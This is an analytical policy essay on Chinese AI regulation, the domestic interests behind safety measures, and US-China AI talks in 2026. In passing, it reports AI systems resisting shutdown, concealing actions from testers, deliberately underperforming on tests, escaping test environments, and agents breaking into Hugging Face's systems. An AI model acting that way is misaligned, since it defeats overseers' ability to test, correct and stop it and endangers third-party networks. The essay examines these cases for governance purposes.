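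| **Epidemic rules:** accepted, in force from 2007 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| **Nuclear test ban:** signed in 1996, not ratified | Stay out | Stop testing early and sign* | Sign when isolated* | Sign after winning concessions* | Stay out |
| **Landmine treaty:** refused in 1997 | Stay out | Unclear | Unclear, since other powers refused | Unclear | Stay out, because the army objects |
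| **Global Methane Pledge:** not joined by 2025 | Unclear, since the gains may not cover the cost | Join* | Unclear, since Russia and India stayed out | Stay out unless offered something* | Unclear |

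## Chinese domestic interests that favour AI safety measures

In the ozone and climate cases, domestic gains mattered most when they would go to an influential ministry or industry. Several Chinese agencies and companies, and much of the public, would gain from safer AI. Their interests have already led China to adopt what Sheehan considers the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations.

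China wrote most of these rules to deal with political speech, fraud and harm to children. The catastrophic risks come mainly from *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. They could also cause a *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If a measure against these risks also reduced fraud, that would be a co-benefit, separate from the harm avoided by preventing a catastrophe.

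### Information control and the registration system

The Communist Party wants to control what people in China read, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, does much of that work. A chatbot can produce forbidden political content faster than censors can delete it, so the CAC makes developers prevent it in advance. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a safety assessment and register before offering the Chinese public an AI service that could influence opinion. The process has five main steps:

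1. The developer tests its model and training data and writes a report. It can hire an outside assessor.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its blocked keywords and test questions, and files details of its algorithm separately.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the model and passes the application to Beijing.
4. The CAC can ask for changes. If it is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list, and the company has to display its registration number.
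5. After release, the company has to keep monitoring the service, and regulators can order corrections or suspend it.

The files cover more than censorship. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists human oversight, risk management and assessments of accuracy and cybersecurity among the things developers must disclose.

Technical standards turn these general duties into tests. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the main one in 2024. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens state power or socialist values. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of those acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, but it may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample it ought to answer, on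 subjects such as Chinese history. A national standard with much the same tests replaced this one in November 2025. The new standard is not legally binding, but companies that ignored it would struggle to register.

TC260 also told developers, in a general clause of the 2024 standard, to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it attached no test to that clause.

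The regulator's power to keep a model from the public until it passes testing is the part of this system that is useful against catastrophic risk. Sheehan writes that the rules did not dramatically slow innovation, which suggests that companies can tolerate testing before release. But registration does not cover models that a company uses only internally or sells only abroad. It is also unclear whether registration covers publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without its developer.

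### Fraud, labelling and companion chatbots

In 2023, police in the northern city of Baotou reported that a man had sent 4.3 million yuan to a fraudster who used AI to imitate a friend's face on a video call. Both the police and the public want fewer such crimes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also wants to know where false videos come from, so tracing them serves both information control and consumer protection.

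Labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Developers must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and embed hidden data in the file to identify the company that made the content. Social media platforms must check for the hidden data and tell users what they find. If a video lacks this data but looks synthetic, the platform must mark it as suspected AI content.

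The CAC enforces these rules. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator punished ByteDance's video apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also reports stricter enforcement this year, driven largely by labelling. Labels could help people abroad recognise videos made with Chinese apps, but a fraudster can remove the hidden data or use a tool that doesn't add labels.

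Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, made parents fear for their children and officials fear that lonely users would become dependent. The CAC and four other agencies issued a final rule on these chatbots on 10 April 2026, and it has been in force since 15 July. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, explains in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, published in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, that the December 2025 draft covered all human-like AI, whereas the final rule covers only services that provide continuous emotional interaction. The final rule exempts tutoring bots and office assistants.

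The agencies also dropped a duty to have a human take over when a user seemed suicidal, and replaced it with a looser one. Companies got relief on most points, but protection for children, which parents care about most, became stricter.

This interest could support tests of whether a model manipulates people in long conversations. Researchers could use the same methods to study deception, which also matters for loss of control. The rule itself mainly protects Chinese users.

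### Reliable AI for industry

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants factories, hospitals and banks to use AI, but these organisations will hesitate to adopt it if it makes expensive mistakes. In August 2025 the State Council launched its AI Plus campaign, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks themselves, such as booking travel or changing a company's files.

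The ministry's research academy, CAICT, argues in its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that the industry can develop well only if safety is part of this growth. CAICT also admits that AI is harder to test than ordinary software. American officials and companies have similar concerns. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from government and industry and found that reliability was one of the subjects on which the two countries agreed most.

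AI agents made the concern more urgent. Early in 2026, many people in China installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer. AI Safety in China describes warnings from several agencies, new standards, and safety checks on the cloud platforms that offered OpenClaw. In May, the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on agents. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, explains that under these guidelines developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

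On 4 November, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, signed a voluntary pact on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, some on security and user protection and others on connecting agents to each other and speeding up their adoption by industry. Chinese rules on agents are therefore much softer than those on labelling.

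Chinese factory owners have good reason to pay for AI agents with limited permissions, complete logs and a working stop button. These features also protect people abroad, because a runaway agent in Suzhou could attack a server in Frankfurt. But factories will mostly pay to prevent common failures. A model could work reliably for years while hiding its capabilities from testers, and this would cost its owner nothing until it caused a problem.

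### Cyberattacks, open weights and foreign trust

The Ministry of State Security has the most direct interest in preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks. On 13 September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that the American models Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He asked for stronger AI security in all areas.

Restricting Chinese models would not reduce the threat from American models such as Mythos. A ministry worried about American models might want Chinese companies to build stronger ones, so that defenders can find weaknesses before attackers do. This worry would give it a reason to support tests of Chinese models only if it also expected criminals or foreign agents to use those models against China.

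Some evidence suggests that officials worry about Chinese models. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of those that discover vulnerabilities. The controls could protect people abroad, but a government could also adopt them to keep useful weapons to itself. Concordia AI judges that the controls would not end the publication of model weights.

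Chinese developers have a commercial reason to keep publishing open-weight models. Customers can inspect and adapt these models, and a foreign bank can run them without sending data to China. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used China's GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July, because more restricted American models were less useful for the job. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts expected Beijing might soon have to choose between publishing open-weight models and tightening security.

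Chinese AI companies' need for foreign customers' trust could also favour safety measures. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British government test, which could make it harder for the company to win British customers. That month Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving this reason for a delay. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. By late October the weights were public, and anyone running the model on their own computers could leave out the screening.

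In *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on a Russian security news site, Antipov (2026) reports that only nine of 857 releases, about 1 percent, came with a public risk assessment before launch. Some companies may have tested privately, but private tests do little to win over foreign customers. If buyers chose models mainly for their safety records, far more developers would publish risk assessments.

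### Agencies competing for authority

At least eight Chinese bodies have some claim to authority over AI policy, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry and science ministries, the police and the army. A new safety measure gives one of them staff, budget and influence. In the ozone case, for example, China's environment agency grew by managing foreign grants.

The CAC's main instrument is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of the latest version, lists two institutes close to the CAC among the drafters. The industry ministry has its own experts at CAICT,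 which has extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks.

Rivalry between government bodies can produce more testing, as each tries to prove its competence, but it can also produce overlapping tests that nobody uses to stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that the bodies with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. An ambitious agency would cite this lack of capacity when asking for money. But it would gain as much from a large programme on chatbot etiquette as from one on biological weapons, so its ambition does not determine which risks it tests.

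### Adding catastrophic risks to registration

If the CAC wanted to use registration to test AI models for loss of control and for whether they help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it could begin by having TC260 add these tests to the standard, which would not need a new law. Deciding what to measure would be harder.

The current tests measure how often a model refuses. A 95 percent refusal rate may be enough to make political content inconvenient to obtain, but it would be far too low for biological weapons. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40 percent chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and someone who tried fifty times would have a 92 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent, but persistent users also learn which wordings work. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop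 refusing.

Testers would therefore have to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. For biology, specialists would check whether the model can help a trained person through steps that are hard to learn from published papers. For cyberattacks, testers would have the model try to break into copies of real networks. For loss of control, they would give an agent a task and see whether it resists shutdown, copies itself or misleads them.

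In the national broadcaster 央广网's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a division of work in which the company assesses its own model, a third party verifies the result, and the regulator carries out spot checks. CAICT could verify the cyber tests. The biology tests would need pathogen experts, perhaps from China's disease control agency, who would have to keep the questions secret. For loss-of-control tests, the CAC could draw on the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and on Concordia AI, which already run such evaluations.

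China would need to train more testers first. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing. TC260 also warns that some models perform worse on purpose when they detect a test, which makes it harder to test for loss of control.

No official price exists, so the costs below are invented to show their rough proportions. A week of a specialist's work costs $5,000.

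| Test | Specialists | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 30 weeks: $150,000 | $10,000 | $160,000 |
| Cyberattacks | 12 weeks: $60,000 | 100 tasks × 20 attempts × $25 = $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Loss of control | 16 weeks: $80,000 | 200 situations × 50 runs × $5 = $50,000 | $130,000 |

A full set of tests costs $400,000 per model. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Testing them all would cost about $400 million, but testing only the 20 most capable would cost $8 million. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would therefore want a threshold that exempts weaker models.

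Delay would cost the leading companies more than the tests would. A three-week delay in releasing a model expected to earn $100 million in its first year would cost a company about $5.8 million in sales, roughly 14 times the price of testing. A rival abroad might also release a better model in those weeks. Companies would press for quick tests, and the CAC would need enough staff to provide them.

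The burden would be greatest when a model failed. The CAC would need the power to stop a company from publishing the model's weights or using it internally. Registration does not clearly give it that power, but new legislation might. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, describes plans for standards that begin at the development stage and a law on important uses of AI. The reports give no timetable.

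Adding biology tests would take the CAC fairly little extra work because it already has the forms, offices and legal authority to test chatbots. But the tests would give it little additional control over information, so it has little domestic reason to confront the leading AI companies over them unless bodies with more at stake, such as the health authorities or the security ministry, ask for the tests.

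### Measures that protect people abroad

Content control may do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. A model can follow every rule on political speech and still be able to design a virus. Rules on AI companions protect users, and labels on AI-generated content protect users and help the authorities trace it. These measures bring domestic gains, but China could strengthen all of them without making anyone outside the country noticeably safer.

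Other measures would protect foreigners regardless of why China adopted them. Limits on publishing the weights of a dangerous model would keep it from criminals in every country. Secure storage of unpublished weights would do the same, and would also help Chinese companies protect their trade secrets. A reliable way to shut down AI agents mainly protects their users, but it also protects other people's networks.

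The benefits of testing AI models for biological risks are mostly global. China would benefit if the tests prevented a pandemic, but an attacker refused by a Chinese model could use a dangerous foreign one. China's safety would therefore depend partly on what other countries did, as it does with carbon dioxide emissions. Testing for cyber risks has a larger domestic benefit, because criminals who use Chinese models often have Chinese victims.

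Content control might indirectly help AI safety, and the best reason to think so is that the same office can run both kinds of measure. Sheehan points out that regulators adapted their information-control tools to labelling, AI companions and AI agents. But each new use also met a domestic demand.

### Do officials fear loss of control?

TC260 has described the dangers of AI in increasingly specific terms. In its first framework, published in 2024, it wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

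TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It calls for vigilance about whether progress will outpace people's ability to predict and control it. A box describes models that disabled a shutdown script, concealed their actions from testers, and broke out of a test to enter real systems. TC260 also wants countries to agree on principles for catastrophic risks.

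In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping himself called for better measures "to forestall loss of control", along with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. On 24 September he told Donald Trump's White House that AI development should remain under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, made a similar point in 2023, before the current models existed, saying that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

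MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and similar statements. MIRI, an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, chose quotations that support cooperation, so they are not a balanced sample. They do show that people well beyond one committee share the concern.

Some of China's leading computer scientists are concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

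Yao and Zeng also help lead CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely while investing heavily in AI. China Focus adds that the network's closeness to the state gives it influence at home but makes foreigners doubt its independence.

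None of the co-benefits explains these warnings well, because a regulator can censor chatbots or catch fraudsters without mentioning self-improving AI. The Party's desire to keep power explains them better. The Party tolerates no rival centre of authority, and an AI system that nobody could switch off would be one. That motive is still a response to the threat, just as cutting emissions for fear of unrest over droughts is a response to climate change.

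Sceptics can point to the same documents. In its 2026 framework, TC260 makes innovation and development the first priority. It also lists foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a safety risk, so its idea of safety includes independence from the United States. Officials often say that AI must be "controllable", which can refer to state control of companies as much as to human control of AI. TC260 published the framework with a full English translation, which suggests that it partly aimed to impress foreign governments.

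Other evidence suggests that loss of control ranks low among officials' practical concerns. AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as mostly regarding AI as powerful but governable. An analyst said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese leaders had put AI safety on the agenda without deciding what they thought of it.

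Beijing also shows little interest in slowing down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the leading developers jointly pace their progress, with China's cooperation. In *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. A government could reject that plan and still fear AI's dangers, particularly if it thought the plan would preserve an American lead.

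There is less evidence of threat recognition, because the warnings have changed few binding rules. The law scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the safety framework is voluntary, though regulators may use it as a benchmark. An AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises better oversight but gives developers no new binding duties. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage, like the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. China has no comparable binding test for AI models before release.

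Companies have not kept up with the warnings either. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but those against loss of control had stagnated. Chinese officials probably do take loss of control seriously, since the warnings have grown more specific over three years and reached the top of the government. But officials have not yet shown that they would hold back a competitive Chinese model because of that risk.

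In the table below, evidence is strong where an interest has already led to binding rules of the kind described, moderate where it has led only to guidance, proposals or isolated action, and weak where the match is mostly inferred.

| Interest and who holds it | Measure it could support | Whom the measure protects | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information control: the Party and the CAC | Registration and content tests before public release | Mainly the Party | Strong |
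| Information control: the Party and the CAC | Tests for biological weapons, added to registration | People everywhere | Weak: the CAC has the procedure but little to gain |
| Less fraud and harm to minors: police, parents and the CAC | Labels and limits on companion chatbots | Mainly users in China | Strong: rules in force since 2025 and 2026 |
| Reliable AI: the industry ministry and business users | Stop controls, logs and limited permissions for agents | Users first, then other people's networks | Moderate: guidelines and a voluntary pact |
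| Defence against cyberattacks: the security ministry and network operators | Cyber tests and limits on publishing dangerous weights | China and other countries | Moderate: proposed export controls, but much of the fear concerns American models |
| Foreign trust: developers that sell abroad | Published risk assessments and delayed release of weights | Foreign users and the wider public | Weak to moderate: a few companies act, most do not |
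| The Party's authority over AI that might escape: national leaders | Loss-of-control tests and emergency plans | People everywhere | Moderate for concern, weak for binding rules |
| Authority and budgets: the CAC, the industry ministry and their institutes | New standards and testing centres | Depends on which risks they test | Moderate: yearly frameworks and rival benchmarks |

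## AI safety measures with few domestic gains

Some measures against catastrophic AI risk would require China to give up capability, secrecy or market share, and hardly anyone in China would profit from them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up with the United States. The table applies the decision rule to four such measures.

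| Measure | Cost to China | Gain inside China | Does its value to China depend on US restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training the strongest models | Weaker models for industry and the army, and perhaps a permanent American lead | Some savings on chips and electricity | Almost entirely |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Foreign users for the companies that publish their models | Fewer tools for criminals in China, better protection of trade secrets | Only a little |
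| Inspection of data centres by foreigners | Secrets about chips, companies and military work | Almost none, since Chinese officials can inspect the sites themselves | Entirely |
| Prompt reporting of serious incidents to other governments | Embarrassment, and clues to weaknesses that a rival could exploit | National leaders may hear of failures sooner | Partly, because China gains most if Washington also reports |

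### Limits on training

A training limit could cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid companies to train models beyond a certain level of ability until they can show that the result would be safe. The details matter to China because its best models are slightly behind the American ones. China could still catch up if both countries had to stop at the level of today's best model, but the American lead would become permanent if each had to stop at its own current level.

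Even a fair limit does little for China unless the United States also keeps to it. To use invented numbers, suppose the expected harm to China is 20 if both countries keep training stronger models, 18 if only the United States does, 8 if only China does and zero if both stop. Most of the danger comes from the American models because they are more advanced. Stronger models also have a value for China, which depends on its position relative to the United States. Suppose that value is 10 if both countries continue, −20 if only the United States does, 20 if only China does and zero if both stop.

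| What the United States does | Harm China avoids by stopping | Cost to China of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues whatever China does | 20 − 18 = 2 | 10 − (−20) = 30 | China continues |
| Stops whatever China does | 8 − 0 = 8 | 20 − 0 = 20 | China continues |
| Stops only if China stops | 20 − 0 = 20 | 10 − 0 = 10 | China stops |

With these numbers, China continues even if the United States stops unconditionally, because China then has a chance to take the lead. It stops only if American restraint depends on China stopping too. With coal, by contrast, cleaner air gave China a reason to act before other countries or without them.

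China would also have to believe that the United States was stopping. If the Americans keep their promise, China has a net gain of 10. If they secretly continue, China gives up 30 to avoid harm worth 2, a net loss of 28. China should therefore accept only if it puts the chance of cheating below 10 ÷ 38, or about 26 percent. American leaders would make a similar calculation about China.

### Weights, inspections and incident reports

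Inspection could reduce that doubt. It does not make any model safer by itself, and its value to China lies in what it reveals about American data centres. In return, foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres could learn how many American chips China has, how many of them it obtained despite export controls, and how well its own chips work. They might also see military work. China resisted intrusive inspections in the nuclear test ban talks and "invasive" checks in the pandemic talks, and an American government would have its own military secrets to protect. Domestic gains give China less reason to accept inspection than to accept any of the other three measures.

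The benefit to China of limiting the release of model weights depends much less on what Washington does. The leading American companies already keep the weights of their strongest models private, so criminals who want a powerful model that nobody can switch off are likely to look for a Chinese one. China could remove much of that danger on its own, including the threat to Chinese networks, by withholding the weights of its most dangerous models.

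But the same fact makes such a limit hard to negotiate. Under a rule against publishing dangerous model weights, Chinese companies would lose customers, while their American competitors would have to change almost nothing. Beijing could reasonably demand something in exchange. China would lose less if the rule covered only models that had failed tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because companies could keep publishing the rest.

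Incident reporting is the least demanding of the four measures, but it can hurt whoever has to admit the failure. A company that reports an escaped agent may lose customers, and a government that passes the report to a rival may reveal which of its networks are weak. As with disease outbreaks, an early warning may benefit the country as a whole even if the people who have to send it would rather keep it to themselves. China would gain mainly from receiving American warnings. For example, Chinese network operators would have had good reason to want early notice of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

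### Paying with chips

Where China would gain too little at home, other countries could offer it something in return for joining, as they did with funding for ozone. China no longer needs a few hundred million dollars from foreign donors, so money is unlikely to persuade it to join. The obvious offer is looser American export controls on AI chips.

How much China would concede in exchange for American chips is uncertain. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the most advanced one that China can buy with a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, cites the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips. He also thinks the Chinese effort is probably many years behind. If he is right, Beijing is accepting weaker computing now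 to escape its dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and an offer of more H200s would do little to persuade it. Better chips would be a stronger inducement, but China would have to expect the next administration to stop selling them.

A deeper problem with offering chips is that they could increase the danger the safety measure is meant to reduce. The Multilateral Fund paid for substitutes, so a refrigerator factory that took the money no longer needed CFCs. Chips, however, are the main material for training stronger models. If the United States offered China better chips in exchange for a training limit, it would give China the means to break the limit, and each shipment would increase what China could gain by breaking it. Chips suit the other three measures better, but the same problem could arise there.

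Renting out computing power would avoid part of this difficulty. If a Chinese company trains its models on American chips in a data centre in Malaysia, the owner can monitor how much computing power the company uses and cut off access if China breaks the agreement. The Fund's sector payments were conditional in the same way. But on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and the new restrictions also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

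### Safety conditions for market access

A trade penalty would work through companies that sell abroad. A group of countries could, for example, let their banks, hospitals and public agencies use a foreign AI model only if its home country has joined an agreement on testing and incident reports. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave China's refrigerator makers a reason to lobby for ratification, and Chinese AI developers might lobby for joining an AI agreement if their foreign sales depended on it.

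Denying market access would only partly constrain AI developers. Customs officers can stop a refrigerator at the border, but anyone can download published weights, so restrictions would bind regulated buyers and would not stop criminals. They would also cover only the models a company offers abroad, so a laboratory could keep training a more dangerous model for its own use or for the Chinese army. Conditions on market access are therefore a plausible way to secure testing, reporting and perhaps limits on weight release, but a poor way to limit training.

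The United States is also badly placed to apply this penalty, because it is restricting Chinese technology companies for reasons that no safety agreement would remove. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output (distillation). China called the accusation groundless. A company that expects the American market to stay closed has nothing to lose there by refusing inspections. The penalty would have more force in European and Asian markets, which are more open to Chinese models.

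### Sheehan's case for safety in parallel

Sheehan argues that the United States should not give China anything in exchange for AI safety promises, and should walk away if Chinese officials come to the talks only to trade such promises for chips. In Sheehan's view, AI safety is a complex problem that keeps changing, and solving it takes a lasting motivation that concessions can't create. Sheehan instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own security and makes the most important decisions at home, and binding agreements would be a bonus.

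The ozone record is a partial answer to this. China's ministries were very half-hearted in 1990, but payment still brought large cuts because the Fund could define what it was paying for. It is easy to count tonnes of halon and to see that a production line has closed.

Much AI safety work is harder to measure. A developer paid to test its models could run every required test, train the model to pass them and learn nothing about whether the model hides its abilities. Sheehan's argument is strong for this kind of work but weaker for the measures in this section, because outsiders can see whether a company has published a model's weights or a government has let inspectors in. With enough access, they could also estimate how much computing power a training run used. Paid compliance can still fail, as it did when foam makers went back to using CFC-11, and air sampling can't detect a secret training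 run as it can CFC-11 emissions.

The objection to chips is sound, but mainly because chips are a dangerous thing to offer in exchange. Sheehan's broader claim, that a concession to another country cannot produce real safety, holds for research and testing but is too strong for simple prohibitions.

Under Sheehan's proposal, official talks would still have two uses. They would help each side get better at safety, for example by sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control, and they would let each side know what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, leaders will assume their rival has abandoned caution and feel more pressure to do the same. Sheehan does not expect the two governments to trust each other. American officials cannot assume that China tests for a particular danger, but they can usually tell from a long technical conversation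 whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about it.

Such talks also carry a risk for China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read such assessments too, and may respond by sending delegates who know little or disclose little.

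RAND, an American research institute that works on security policy, has warned that shared safety technology can also help a rival. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful to both a hospital and a military hacker. Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can be hard to separate from building it, and proposes sharing only what adds far more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Sheehan would want even an adversary to use it. Whether that is a good trade depends on what one fears most from China. The safety gain matters more if the main danger is an accident. But if the main danger is a deliberate attack using a model that works as intended, the extra safety protects nobody outside China and the added capability increases the danger.

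In terms of the decision rule, safety in parallel covers measures that a country would adopt whatever its rival did, such as better tests, secure storage of model weights and reliable stop controls. It excludes a limit on training, because China would benefit almost entirely from the American limit it got in return. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

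### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. Sheehan and Chow write that the two countries agreed to start one, but Lim and Kok report that the two sides did not formalise the idea at the time.

After meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Bessent announced that the dialogue had been established and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that a first dialogue had taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The dialogue was part of regular trade consultations in which the two governments were also negotiating tariff cuts. Discussing AI and tariffs in the same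 consultations makes it easier to propose the kind of bargain Sheehan warns against.

Trump expected little from the summit in Washington that week. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China took the same position.

The Chinese and US governments published the results on 26 September, Beijing time. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, hold an AI dialogue in November and sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. They also extended their trade truce by two months.

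The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says that both sides agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese announcement calls the subject artificial intelligence (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). The two versions agree on the substance, but neither version specifies which incidents are serious enough to report or what a report has to contain.

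Those details will decide whether the channel is useful. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first mechanism between the two countries specifically for AI crises, with named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Sun thinks it can work without trust because it rests on weaknesses that both countries share. But earlier direct lines have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, added that the plan leaves out private companies, which would usually be the first to know of an incident.

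On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. The tighter chip controls followed six days later, three days before the leaders met.

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In the American account, given by Bessent the next day, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible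 with Bessent's account but much less specific.

The evidence for a wider agreement is weak. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails, and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Reuters' account of Bessent's remarks mentions human involvement "and other safeguards" in military use, but no general agreement on guardrails. Trump also spoke against strong regulation that day. Until one of the governments publishes a text, it is safer not to treat Trump's remark as a commitment by China.

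It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. As reported by Reuters, Bessent's description of the trip mentions the leaders' own conversation but no separate session on AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

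### Cheap and costly commitments

China has given up very little in these talks. A dialogue commits it only to talking, and it can decide what to report through the incident channel. The military pledge lets both armies decide what counts as "major", and generals have their own reasons to keep a machine from starting a war.

Every explanation predicts that China would accept such terms. A government interested only in domestic gains would accept them to keep the tariff cuts and the trade truce on course. A government worried about AI would want the warnings, and one that cared about its reputation would want to look responsible beside an American president who rejects regulation. China's agreement is therefore almost no help in determining which of these motives it has.

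The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, but China still went ahead with it and, according to Bessent, made the pledge. This is modest evidence that China does not demand looser controls in return for every step on AI safety, though it may well demand them for a step that requires it to give something up.

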